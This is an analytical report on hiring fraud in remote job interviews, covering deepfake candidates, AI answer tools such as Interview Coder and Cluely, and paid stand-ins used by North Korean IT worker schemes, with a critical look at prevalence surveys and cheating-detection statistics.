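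Reports differ on how much fraud there was among applicants for Ivan's job. Aldrich reports that more than a third of 300 profiles were fraudulent, while Shahbuddin says slightly over 20% of applicants matched known patterns of fraud. Pindrop's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that about 100 of 827 applications (12%) had fake identities. The first and last figures may describe the same 100 people, divided first by the profiles Pindrop examined and then by all applications. The 20% probably comes from the later review, which used a new list of warning signs. A small change of method nearly triples the apparent rate of fraud, and none of these percentages measures altered video.

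Surveys and forecasts give much larger numbers. Fortune also reports a survey of hiring managers by the careers website Resume Genius. *41% of Organizations Have Hired a Fake Candidate* (Sutherland, 2026) reports a survey of IT, security and fraud leaders by GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection. Gartner (2025) has published a survey of jobseekers and a forecast.

| Claim | Who reported it | What it counts |
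|---|---|---|
| 1 applicant in 541 | Pindrop | Face swaps found in one pool of applicants |
| 17% of hiring managers | Resume Genius | Managers who say they have met a candidate using deepfake video |
| 41% of leaders | GetReal Security | Leaders who say their company has hired a fraudulent candidate of any kind |
| 6% of 3,000 candidates | Gartner | People who admit posing as someone else in an interview, or having someone pose as them |
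| One profile in four by 2028 | Gartner | Fake candidate profiles worldwide |

The 17% and one-in-541 figures could both be true. If one candidate in 500 uses a face swap, a manager who has interviewed 93 people has a 17% chance of having met at least one who did. The survey measures the share of managers who have ever had this happen, which grows as they interview more people. The result also depends on the managers' own judgement, and they may mistake a bad connection for a deepfake or a good deepfake for a real person.

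GetReal's 41% covers fraudulent candidates in general, who might have had a forged licence or an invented degree, so it doesn't measure deepfakes. Gartner's 6% covers impersonation, which mostly means one real person sitting in for another.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In a July 2025 press release, Gartner predicted that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, but it did not explain how it arrived at the number. In October, Gartner wrote that the profiles would "be fake and contain material identity misrepresentation", which covers any serious lie about who the applicant is. The forecast appears to come from Gartner's report *Predicts 2025*, which Aldrich cites, so it probably predates the survey that found the 6%, although the press release puts the two side by side.

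People who sell detection have stretched the forecast further. Aldrich took the roughly 5 million people whom US employers hire each month, assumed three to six interviews per hire, and concluded that hiring managers "could face 45-90 million deepfake candidate profiles this year". Her estimate requires a quarter of all interviews in 2025 to have involved a deepfake. She applied a forecast for 2028 to 2025, counted interviews as profiles, and counted every fake profile as a deepfake.

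Gartner's own version is more plausible than it sounds, because a few people can produce many profiles. The North Korean team whose records Nisos obtained sent an average of 7,586 applications per operative in nine months. If an honest jobseeker sends 100 in the same period, one such operative for every 228 honest jobseekers would make a quarter of all applications fake. Fewer than 1% of applicants would be impostors, and recruiters would reject most of their applications before a video interview.

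## Interview Coder and Cluely: AI answers during live interviews

A candidate who reads out AI-written answers from an interview assistant during a video interview can pass every identity check, because they are misrepresenting only their ability.

### From a side window to a product

In October 2024, xAI co-founder Greg Yang wrote on X that a candidate had tried to use Anthropic's Claude during an interview but it was "way too obvious", Fortune (2024) reported. Candidates at the time typed the question into a chatbot and read the reply from the side of the screen.

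Chungin "Roy" Lee and Neel Shanmugam, who dropped out of Columbia University, built Interview Coder, software that supplies AI answers during live interviews. Rumage reports in *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (2026) that they designed it for the kind of programming puzzle found on LeetCode, a website where people practise for technical interviews. Lee posted a YouTube video showing how he had used such software to win an internship offer from Amazon. He lost the offer and faced disciplinary action from the university.

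The pair's other product, Cluely, launched in 2025 with advertising that encouraged people to "cheat on everything", from job interviews to sales calls. According to Vijayvergiya's *How AI Interviews Detect Cheating* (2026), 70,000 people signed up in the first week, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later led a $15 million investment. Vijayvergiya co-founded Fabric, which sells AI-run job interviews with built-in cheating detection, so his business benefits if Cluely seems large and threatening. The sign-ups also do not show that anyone used the app in an interview.

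Both products were still on detection companies' lists of tools to screen for in August 2026, according to Fabric's *AI Interview Cheating Detection* (2026). By then the two products had many competitors, which advertise with staged videos of candidates reading out answers while an interviewer suspects nothing. The lists show that detection companies still took Interview Coder and Cluely seriously, but they don't show how many people pay for them.

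### How an interview assistant works

The software captures the question by turning the interviewer's speech into text or by reading a coding problem from the screen. It then passes the question to a language model, often with the candidate's CV, so the answer fits the career the candidate claims. It displays the answer where only the candidate can see it, such as on a phone or in a translucent window over the video call. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) puts the delay at three to five seconds.

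Coding puzzles suit these tools well. The written problem contains everything needed to solve it, an interviewer can check the answer, and models have learned from the many similar problems and solutions online. The tools are less suited to a question about why a candidate's last project ran late, which depends on facts the model does not have. Fabric's software flagged 48% of candidates for technical jobs and 12% for sales jobs. Vijayvergiya attributes the gap partly to the more objective questions in technical interviews and partly to technical candidates' greater willingness to try new tools.

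Passing a live interview signals months or years of study only if the candidate has to think unaided, and an assistant replaces that study with a subscription. Vijayvergiya puts the price of such tools at $20 to $50 a month, while Flanagan (2026), in *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells*, gives $50 to $150 for Cluely. Either price is trivial next to an engineer's salary.

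The user still has to listen, read, pick out the relevant part of the answer and speak naturally, all at once. Fabric argues that this strain produces visible habits, and interviewers describe some. Cristina Flaschen, who founded the software company Pandium, told Rumage that one candidate struggled to expand on anything in his own CV, including a company he had supposedly co-founded, and that she then saw AI-written text reflected in his glasses.

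Flaschen's questions about the CV had therefore given her a reason for doubt before she saw the reflection. Another recruiter, Marshall Scabet, suspected that a sales candidate's answers were too polished, so he had her act out a conversation with a reluctant customer, and she did badly. Flanagan argues from cases like these that employers should pay for trained interviewers who ask follow-up questions, because generated answers rarely hold up under them. He was writing for SocialTalent, which sells interviewer training.

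The advice to ask follow-up questions seems sound, but an AI assistant picks up those questions too, and better models write better replies to them. A follow-up works best when the answer depends on something the candidate did and the interviewer knows enough to notice a made-up answer. Junior candidates with no past projects give the interviewer less to ask about, and Fabric flagged junior candidates at nearly double the rate of experienced ones.

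### Whether the help gets people hired

Cowgill and colleagues could measure how ChatGPT affected evaluators' judgements because they controlled which pitches it had improved. Researchers could do the same for interviews by running mock interviews in which they tell some candidates to use an assistant and others not to, without telling the interviewers who is using one. The difference in pass rates between the groups would show how much the assistant helps. The interviewers' accusations would give the detection rate among candidates who used the assistant and the false positive rate among those who didn't.

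Researchers can't get those numbers from real interviews because nobody knows for certain who cheated. Fabric's report, the most detailed account of real interviews, covers 19,368 interviews that its AI conducted between July 2025 and January 2026. The software flagged 7,457, or 38.5%. Of the flagged candidates, 61% scored at least 7 out of 10, which the report treats as a pass. Vijayvergiya concludes that cheating works and that interview scores alone will not catch it.

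The 61% figure may overstate how well cheating works. Vijayvergiya advises employers to treat a perfect solution written without hesitation as suspicious. If the software uses a similar rule, excellent answers raise both a candidate's score and the chance of a flag, so some of the candidates counted as successful cheaters will be honest people who interviewed well. The interviews were also the easiest kind to cheat in, because an AI asked the questions and no person was listening.

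Vijayvergiya, quoted by Flanagan, described a candidate at a large IT services company in Mumbai who passed every virtual round and then, within a week, failed completely on a customer's project. He offers this as an example of AI assistance, but it would fit proxy interviewing equally well. A client cannot tell from poor work whether the person read the interview answers from a screen or had someone else attend the interview.

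### What the prevalence figures count

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British body whose 290 members include Rolls-Royce and Accenture, surveys graduate recruiters every year. In October 2026, it reported that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during selection, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). AI use in interviews and online assessments was the most common form. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview.

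As in the survey of managers about deepfakes, one suspicious candidate is enough to put an employer in the 92%. If 5% of candidates cheat, an employer that interviews 50 people and notices every case has a 92% chance of meeting at least one cheat (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). An employer that interviews 50 honest candidates, with a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each, is just as likely to report a suspicion. Employers probably did not start interviewing far more people, so the rise from 78% is still informative, but it may reflect more cheating, more alertness to cheating, or both. In the same survey, 47% of employers reported occasional misconduct, up from 27% in 2024.

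Other surveys ask candidates whether they have used AI. Rumage reports that in a survey by Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in a job interview. Prospects Luminate, which publishes research on graduate careers, reports that one student in ten had used AI in online tests or interviews. People may hide cheating even in anonymous surveys, but Blind's users may be more inclined to use AI than other workers.

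Figures from companies that sell tests and cheating detection are counts of flagged cases. CodeSignal, which sells skills tests, flagged 35% of its supervised tests in 2025 for integrity problems, up from 16% in 2024, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). The 35% includes plagiarism and stand-ins as well as AI use, and it comes from tests rather than interviews, so it does not confirm Fabric's 38.5%, though the two figures are close.

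| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5% | Fabric | Interviews that its software judged more than 40% likely to involve cheating |
| 35% | CodeSignal | Supervised skills tests flagged for any integrity problem |
| 20% | Blind | Workers who say they secretly used AI in a job interview |
| 10% | Prospects | Students who say they used AI in online tests or interviews |
| 92% | ISE | Employers that suspected or confirmed any misconduct in selection |
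| 66% | ISE | Employers reporting at least one graduate who misused AI in an interview |
| 32% | Greenhouse | US hiring managers who caught or suspected AI scripts in interviews |

The last row comes from a 2025 survey that HR Dive covered.

Alan Redman, chief science officer of Clevry, which sells tests to employers, told HRreview in *Fears of AI cheating in hiring 'overblown'* that the industry's fear of AI cheating "is out of proportion to what's actually happening". Clevry has a reason to reassure employers about testing, while Fabric has a reason to alarm them.

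### What Fabric's 38.5% can mean

Fabric counts an interview as cheating when its software puts the probability of cheating above 40%. If those probabilities are accurate, a candidate at 41% is more likely to be honest than not. Yet Vijayvergiya's *How Employers Are Trying to Fight Cheating During Interviews* (2026) labels the same 38.5% "Actually detected cheating".

As with face-swap detection, a detector can sound accurate while many of its flags are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 candidates cheat, a detector that catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 10% of honest candidates will flag 90 of each, so half the people it flags are honest.

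The calculation also runs backwards, from the share of flags to the share of cheats. Write F for the share of all candidates flagged, and keep d and f for the shares of cheats and of honest candidates that the detector flags. The share who cheat is then

p = (F − f) / (d − f).

With F at 38.5% and d at 90%, the answer depends heavily on f, the false positive rate.

| Honest candidates wrongly flagged | Implied share who cheat | Share of flagged candidates who are honest |
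|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 17% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% |
| 30% | 14% | 67% |
| 38.5% | 0% | 100% |

Fabric claims to catch 85% of cheating rather than 90%, which hardly changes these results. It has not published its false positive rate, the figure an employer most needs. In an August 2026 article, Fabric said that no vendor publishes this rate and gave two reasons, one being that makers of cheating tools would design their software around it. This is unconvincing, because the rate measures how often a detector flags honest people by mistake, and Fabric had already published its detection rate, which a cheat would find more useful.

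The other reason, that a single rate would mislead most customers, is better. A rate for senior engineers writing Java would not apply to junior applicants for customer support. But a company could publish separate rates for each kind of job.

Fabric reported flagging only 12% of sales candidates, so its software's false positive rate in sales can't be much above 12%, provided it does better than chance. If that rate held for all jobs, the 38.5% flagged overall would imply that about 36% of candidates cheated. But the false positive rate may not carry over to technical interviews, where honest programmers often stop to think, look away from the camera and read code from the screen.

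Among candidates who took more than one Fabric interview, the software flagged 30% every time, 23% sometimes and 47% never. If flags fell at random on 38.5% of interviews, about 15% of people with two interviews would be flagged twice, 47% once and 38% never. The actual flags were much more consistent for each person than that.

Vijayvergiya attributes the pattern to habitual cheating, but honest people's habits could also explain it. Someone who always glances at a second monitor, speaks in rehearsed sentences or pauses before answering in a second language could trigger the software in every interview. The repeat data therefore rules out purely random flagging but does not distinguish cheats from honest people with similar habits.

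*How Candidates Cheat in AI Interviews* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) reports that Fabric's flag rate rose from 9% in July 2025 to 45% by September. The report calls this a threefold increase, but it is fivefold. Vijayvergiya attributes the rise to viral videos and more reliable tools. Both may have contributed, but changes in Fabric's customers or software over those two months could also have affected the rate.

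Candidates' self-reports and the flag data together suggest that between a tenth and a third of candidates secretly use AI in remote interviews, with the rate for junior technical jobs near the top of that range. The range is wide because candidates probably underreport their use and the flag data probably overstate it.

### Honest candidates who look guilty

Human interviewers make the same kind of error as the software. Chris Morrow, who runs the Manchester recruitment agency Digitalent, says that candidates using AI pause, fill time with phrases such as "That's a good question" and then become "super-formal". His agency ends interviews when it detects AI. Tech Times UK notes that these signs are not proof. Nervous people pause, and people who learned English at school may speak it formally. Fabric warns that automated monitoring treats a candidate who looks down at a paper notebook the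 same as one who reads from a phone.

*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites experiments in which being watched during live coding raised candidates' stress and lowered their performance. More visible monitoring could add to that stress, and stressed but honest candidates may pause and stumble in ways that look like cheating.

A second check can make the employer's suspicions much more accurate. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the detector flagged 90 cheats and 90 honest people. Suppose the employer then asks them unscripted questions that 80% of the cheats and 20% of the honest people fail. It now suspects 72 cheats and 18 honest people, so 80% of its suspicions are correct instead of 50%. The gain is smaller if the nerves that triggered the flag also make honest candidates fail the questions.

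In a Greenhouse survey, 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI, as Cawley reported in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026). The survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026).

The 90% is about written applications, before any interview. Kitson reports in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (2026) that employers believed they had rejected real people whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The figure for the UK and Ireland, from 500 respondents, was 89%. Like ISE's 92%, it counts employers who recall at least one case, and few employers learn what became of the people they rejected. It shows that recruiters doubt their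 own judgement, but it does not give a false positive rate.

The survey also shows employers moving the problem from applications to interviews. In the UK and Ireland, 41% of employers already use AI interviews. Daniel Chait, chief executive of Greenhouse, which sells AI voice interviews, recommends offering one to every applicant because only five applications in 100 now lead to an interview. This would give honest applicants whose letters look artificial a first conversation. But Fabric flagged 38.5% of candidates in interviews with no human listener, so the answers could be unreliable too.

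### Tool or deception

Lee and Shanmugam have called LeetCode-style tests useless because they do not reflect the work of software developers. On this view, an interview assistant is like an accountant's calculator, and a candidate who uses one is only showing how they would do the job, since many software companies urge their engineers to use AI every day. Redman does not defend cheating but sees an irony in this, since employers often want people who can use AI well, according to ace.media.

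The evidence on the tests themselves supports only part of the complaint. Romaniuk examined 945 practice questions for programming interviews and found that most of them tested knowledge that could plausibly matter in an ordinary software project. The problem was more the artificial conditions and the piling up of topics beyond what the job needed, though even an unrealistic question can reveal something about the person answering it. In his survey of 911 self-selected people in software, respondents recalled interviews becoming more burdensome since 2005.

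Vijayvergiya counters the calculator argument by saying that an AI assistant misleads the employer. It lets unqualified people imitate the communication and skills of senior staff, so the employer ends up "hiring a subscription that mimics a human". Matt Erhard, managing partner of the recruitment firm Summit Search Group, similarly says that an interviewer can't assess personality and communication style without hearing a candidate's own words.

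These tools undermine interviews mainly because the interviewer doesn't know the candidate is using them. A teacher who allows calculators can set harder questions, but an interviewer who doesn't know about the assistant credits the candidate with the model's reasoning and chooses the next question on that basis. Pandium's two-hour coding test avoids this deception because Flaschen allows AI. Candidates take the test in person with her engineers and have to explain their thinking and debug the code.

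Even an employer that cares only about how well people work with AI learns less when candidates read out AI answers. If ten candidates use similar models, their answers will be similar whatever they know. The employer finds out what the model can do, which it could have tested without interviewing anyone, but not which candidate would notice when the model is wrong.

Another defence is that honest candidates are now at too great a disadvantage. More than half of the respondents to Blind's survey thought AI help in interviews was now the norm, and Vijayvergiya describes genuine candidates who cheat because they assume their rivals do. Suppose ten equally good people compete for one job, and an AI assistant makes a candidate twice as likely to get it as someone without one. If five of them use it, each honest candidate's chance falls from 10% to 6.7%, and one who switches raises it to 12.5%.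 If all ten use it, each is back at 10%, and the employer has lost a way to tell candidates apart.

That explains the behaviour, but cheating still does harm because the first candidates to cheat gain at the expense of the rest. It also gives honest candidates a reason to want rules that employers enforce. Rumage reports that Google and Amazon tell candidates not to use AI and disqualify those they catch, while Meta has been trying an interview that allows it.

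The charge of deception is weaker when an employer has not stated a rule. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers in ten countries. Policies on AI in interviews were still emerging, and respondents were split on whether they preferred candidates who showed AI skills. A single employer may also send candidates mixed messages. In ISE's 2025 survey, 49% of employers had no problem with candidates using AI, mostly for letters, CVs and application forms, yet undisclosed AI use in interviews was the misconduct they reported most often (Tyler, *ISE top 10 stats of 2025 you need to know*, 2025).

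ISE found that 82% of employers now provide guidance on which uses of AI are acceptable, up from 55% in 2025. Someone who secretly uses an assistant after reading such guidance can no longer say they thought it was allowed.

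## Proxy interviewing: paying someone else to appear

In proxy interviewing, someone else attends the interview in the candidate's name, whereas a candidate who reads from an interview assistant still attends. The employer may therefore learn a lot about a capable person who will not be doing the job.

Sometimes the stand-in takes the whole interview, most easily by phone or with the camera off. In other cases the candidate appears on camera and moves their lips while someone out of view speaks. The Connors Group's *Proxy Interviews Exposed* (2023) calls this lip syncing. FloCareer's *Detecting and Preventing a Fraud Hire*, from a company that interviews candidates for employers, describes people who held a microphone over their mouths to hide it.

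After a full substitution, which recruiters call a bait and switch, the employer has never spoken to the person who starts work. In some other schemes, the person named on the documents appears once to show them, and someone else takes the technical interview and does the job.

### Stand-ins before ChatGPT

In *When the person you hire is not the person you hire* (May 2013), published more than nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the IT consultant James Serra described seven programmers who lived together. The one skilled member took interviews for the other six, all juniors, whose CVs listed his experience under their own names. When one of them struggled on a project, he helped, so the client got some of the skill it had interviewed and had less reason to complain. This is one consultant's story, but it covers the whole method of proxy interviewing, which did not require AI.

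Cendyne's blog post *Sketchy Job Interviews* (September 2022) describes an emailed offer to pay someone in the United States to join meetings under another person's name. It also recounts how the developer Connor Tumbleson caught a group impersonating him to get someone hired at another company.

The best-documented early case involves three Americans, prosecuted in Georgia, who lent their identities to overseas IT workers from September 2019 to November 2022. Two of them, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, took drug tests for the workers, according to the Justice Department. The department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026) reports that all three also helped the workers get through video interviews and fingerprinting. Travis was serving in the US Army at the time, and a judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

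### One employee, two screenshots

In January 2023 a man in China sent a CV to a software company in Virginia under the name Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong. Vong was a US citizen who worked in a nail salon in Maryland. The CV falsely claimed that Vong had a degree and 16 years of experience as a developer.

A senior developer at the company interviewed a man who called himself Vong and recommended hiring him. On 28 March the chief executive interviewed the real Vong, who held up his driving licence and passport, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* (2025). The first man was a competent programmer and the second was a citizen with genuine documents, so each interview gave a correct result about a different person.

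The company put its new employee on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. The man in China did the work and spoke at the regular team meetings with his camera off. Some colleagues kept theirs off as well, according to Beck's *The Rabbit Hole*, which is based on the court filings.

In July the company applied for a security clearance for Vong and found that another firm had recently done the same. It fired him for apparently holding two jobs. Both interviewers had taken a screenshot during their calls, but they compared the two only after the firing. *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* (Gerut, 2025) also reports that the pictures showed two different people.

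Vong admitted that at least 13 companies hired him between 2021 and 2024 and paid more than $970,000 for work that other people did. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

### What a stand-in costs

Some people advertise openly for stand-ins. An undated post on SAP Blogs, a site for users of SAP's business software, discusses an advertisement that offered $30 to $50 to a senior consultant with fluent English for "phone interviews ONLY". *Intelligence Bulletin India Hiring Proxy*, from the security company Optiv, describes a more professional service. An Optiv researcher posed as a customer and contacted a stand-in over WhatsApp. The stand-in asked for the job description, the CV, the dates and the interviewers' names, and charged by the hour for both preparation and interviews.

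Suppose a proxy charges $50 an hour and a job takes four hours of interviews and six of preparation. The bill is $500, which someone hired at $100,000 a year earns back in under two working days. In Spence's terms, a weak candidate can now send the same signal for $500 and some risk of discovery, without spending years learning the work. An employer can add interview rounds to raise the bill, but ten more hours would add only $500 and would also take ten hours from every honest candidate.

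North Korean teams pay their stand-ins, whom they call "callers", by the month. Internal files that Flare obtained show that one operator, code-named Sea, hired Hasan, a programmer in Iran. Sea rewrote the CV of an invented American, "Jack Long", to match Hasan's skills, then applied for more than 100 jobs a day in that name. Hasan took the resulting calls. When a caller failed an interview, operators reviewed the recording and gave feedback. Flare counted at least 14 named Iranian recruits at various stages, and at least two of them received formal offers from US employers.

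| Arrangement | Price |
|---|---|
| Phone interviews only, in the advertisement on SAP Blogs | $30–$50 |
| Part-time caller before winning a job (Flare, 2024 offer letter) | $500 a month |
| The same caller after winning a job | $2,700 a month |
| Attending company meetings while others write the code (Flare) | $1,500 a month |
| Recruit placed in a US job (Flare) | $5,000 a month or more |
| The three Georgia defendants, who lent identities and helped with vetting | $3,450 to $51,397 each, about 5% of wages between them |
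| Vong, who lent his identity and showed his documents | a 30% share of the salary, according to Beck |

Callers accept low pay because sanctions leave skilled Iranians with few legal ways to work for Western firms. One recruit complained that $2,700 was less than a European entry-level salary, but took the job.

The Americans took most of the legal risk. The court ordered the three Georgia defendants to forfeit $1.285 million in total, roughly all the wages the employers had paid. Audricus Phagnasay received at least $3,450 for his part and had to forfeit $681,926.

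### Gartner's 6%

Gartner (2025) surveyed 3,000 job candidates in the second quarter of 2025, and 6%, or about 180 people, admitted to interview fraud, either by posing as another candidate or by having someone pose as them. The figure does not include AI-written answers or inflated CVs. Gartner's announcement paraphrases the survey question and combines both groups in one figure, so it does not show how many people were stand-ins and how many used one.

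Sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. Careless answers are a bigger worry, because if 3% of people ticked the box by mistake, half the reported cases would be false. Some people who hired a stand-in will also be too ashamed to admit it, even in a survey, which lowers the figure.

The 6% figure is the share of people who admitted involvement in impersonation, not the share of interviews with an impostor. If each of them had done it in one of 30 interviews, and everyone else had also attended 30, the rate would be one interview in 500.

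A 2024 survey by the website Resume Templates found higher rates of a related practice, having someone else complete an online skills test. More than one jobseeker in ten said they had done this, according to WTOP's *How Job Seekers Are Cheating in the Hiring Process* (2024), and one in ten said they had cheated in interviews, for instance by having someone feed them answers. Stand-ins are plausibly more common in tests, where nobody sees a face. But 15% of respondents said they always cheated when looking for work, which suggests that the sample was unusual or that people read "cheating" very broadly.

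### The FBI's warning of October 2026

Most stand-ins must be working for ordinary candidates, because even 1% of American jobseekers would far outnumber the few thousand IT workers North Korea employs. The North Korean cases are the best documented because investigators have pursued them for years. The fullest account is the FBI's announcement *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026).

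According to the FBI, the workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, join interviews and meetings, confirm false identities, give urine samples and submit fingerprints. They advertise some of these tasks on well-known job boards as small freelance jobs, such as attending an interview for someone, and look for people who are short of money. A common cover story is that the client is from East Asia and needs a temporary presence in the United States. The FBI says the workers have also threatened helpers with violence to keep them from quitting.

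The workers also hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply for as many jobs as possible by hand, or to take the interviews. Increasingly, the workers subcontract the job itself for a fraction of the salary, usually to someone in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country. Subcontracting lets a team hold more jobs than its own programmers have hours for, as long as it keeps winning interviews and finding helpers.

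One job can therefore involve four different people: the person named on the contract, the person who passed the interview, the North Korean who manages the job and the freelancer who writes the code. An employer that discovers the freelancer may think an ordinary employee outsourced their work, and so miss the sanctions problem and the other people who have had access to its systems.

The FBI bases its account on its investigations and gives few numbers. It says "dozens" of North Korean teams hire such helpers, but not how many jobs involved a hired interviewer. Other evidence supports individual parts of this account. The Georgia defendants had helped workers pass drug tests and fingerprinting by 2022, so those services are not new. Flare's files show foreign callers, and in 2025 OpenAI had already seen apparent contractors, some perhaps in Africa, filling in applications. The scale of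 the recruiting and the subcontracting of whole jobs seem to be newer.

The FBI attributes the change to better detection and to law enforcement. It also reports that the workers now keep more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, which fits what agents found in the Texas raids. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* ("North Korea even uses foreigners as proxy interviewees to get IT jobs at Western firms"; Hong, 2026) summarises an NBC News report that gives a similar reason. Employers had begun asking candidates on video to make movements that expose AI filters, or to criticise Kim Jong Un, and a hired foreigner can do both.

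### Stand-ins who turn up in person

The joint alert of 31 July 2026 on North Korean IT workers, published by IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, urges online work platforms to require in-person interviews, among other checks. But it also warns that North Korean workers are increasingly likely to use proxies who join interviews and "even establish in-person contact" to win an employer's trust.

The FBI has had to change its advice as the workers' methods changed. In October 2023 it listed undue concern about a drug test or an in-person meeting as a warning sign. In July 2025 the FBI (2025) told employers to require in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible, to verify identity and location. Fifteen months later it listed drug tests and fingerprinting among the services that workers buy from Americans.

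These tests still stop some attempts. According to one of the weekly reports Flare found, a job at a large US telecommunications company would end that week because of a fingerprint test. Flare does not say whose identity the applicant was using. This matters because the owner of a lent identity can take the test in person, while someone using a stolen identity has to send a helper with a forged document.

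An in-person technical interview is harder to defeat than a drug test because the stand-in has to be able to do the work as well as be in the right city. One North Korean operator offered a recruit in Iran $2,700 a month to impersonate someone else on calls. A local engineer who could pass the same interview in person could earn far more by taking the job, and would risk arrest by posing as someone else. The recommendation and the warning in the joint alert are therefore compatible. Meeting a candidate makes a stand-in more expensive to hire, especially when the candidate has to show skill at the meeting.

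### What AI changes

With AI, each stand-in can do more interviews. Face-swapping lets one person attend under several names, and AI shortens preparation, which lowers the fee when a stand-in charges for that time by the hour.

*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) gives an example of proxy interviewing. McKenzie, an independent researcher, got invited into a North Korean team's Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit called Jasmine, whom the team had chosen for her spoken English. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never taken part in an interview, but within days the team had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. ChatGPT had produced a university and home address for the character she would play, along with a timed five-minute introduction.

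The skilled programmer in Serra's story had to know more than the people he stood in for. Jasmine needed only good English and a script, because other members of the team were already doing technical work for the same client. A fluent speaker could also stand in at technical interviews if an AI interview assistant supplied the answers. McKenzie's account does not show whether this would work, because the meeting was with a chief executive, not a programmer.

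AI may reduce the demand for stand-ins among candidates who apply under their own names. A cheap interview assistant does much of what a hired expert does, and the employer has no mismatch to find because the same person appears at every stage. Gartner and Resume Templates both ran their surveys after ChatGPT's release, so the results can't show whether stand-ins have become more or less common since.

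A worker with a false identity still needs other people for tasks software cannot do, such as giving a urine sample, scanning a fingerprint or meeting a manager in a lobby. The North Korean teams' use of freelancers also complicates Anthropic's argument that AI has removed the limit on how many workers North Korea can deploy. If AI did most of the programming, the teams would have less reason to pay people in Pakistan or Nigeria to do it. Perhaps the freelancers use AI too and the teams are mainly buying their time.

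### Checking that it is the same person

None of the usual steps in a remote hire tests whether the same person appears throughout, but an employer can add checks that do. These checks catch different kinds of substitution.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing images or recordings from each stage | Different people at the interview, the document check and work | A stand-in who keeps attending, or the same false face worn every time |
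| Asking about earlier answers | A new person who was not at the interview | Someone who has seen notes or a recording |
| Meeting on the first day | A worker abroad with no local helper | A helper who comes once, if no interviewer is there |
| Cameras on in ordinary meetings | A worker who does not look like the person interviewed | A paid attendee who passes on other people's work |
| Asking the employee to explain and change their own code live | An attendee who did not write it | Someone with an interview assistant |

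Comparing images is the cheapest check. In 2025 the FBI advised employers to capture images of candidates and compare them with the person who appears at later meetings, because the person who passes the interview is sometimes not the one who does the work. The Virginia company had both pictures by the end of March 2023 and could have exposed Vong before sending him a laptop, but nobody compared them because nobody had been assigned to. A new haircut or a bad camera can make an honest person look different, so a doubtful match is a reason for another call, not for dismissal.

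Questions about earlier answers work best when asked soon after the interview and about memorable things, such as where the candidate got stuck in the coding exercise, because an honest employee may well forget a minor remark from two months ago. The "soft" questions about a candidate's home town or university that the FBI (2025) recommended in January instead test whether the life story is true, and a well-prepared stand-in could answer them at every stage.

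Whether a first-day meeting exposes a proxy depends on who attends. If Vong had come to the office and met only the chief executive, the chief executive would have recognised him from the document check, whereas the senior developer would have seen a stranger. Employers who leave this meeting to an HR officer get a second identity check, which the owner of a lent identity can pass, but do not learn whether the person they meet is the person they interviewed.

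Some frauds begin only after the first day, when a worker hands the job to someone else. Flare and IBM recommend regular live contact with remote staff after hiring to make substitution harder, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The fraudster then has to pay a stand-in every month instead of once, but the cost is not prohibitive. At the $1,500 a month that Flare cites, a stand-in would take about 14% of the salary from a $125,000 job, one of the offers in the North Korean files. Asking employees to walk through their own code costs the fraudster more, because the stand-in then has to understand the work.

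Each of these checks compares a person with their own earlier appearance, which is fairer than judging them by accent, name or nationality. The FBI warned in its October announcement that aggressive controls against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of false positives. It singled out lists of banned names, which can shut out qualified applicants and harm the people whose identities the workers stole.

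## In-person rounds at Google, Cisco and McKinsey

Candidates can more easily use hidden software, altered faces and hired stand-ins when the employer never meets them, so one obvious defence is to meet in person. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a growing number of companies were doing so, including Google, the network equipment maker Cisco and the consulting firm McKinsey. The Dangerous Economist's *AI Is Forcing the Return of the In-Person Job Interview* (2025) reprints parts of the article. The three companies changed different steps of their hiring, and only Google acted mainly because of AI-written answers, though other news outlets cited all three as examples of one trend.

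### What each company changed

In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how AI had affected the company's coding interviews. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he replied that Google would introduce at least one round of in-person interviews "just to make sure the fundamentals are there". He said skill with AI tools was equally important and that being able to generate better code with them was an asset.

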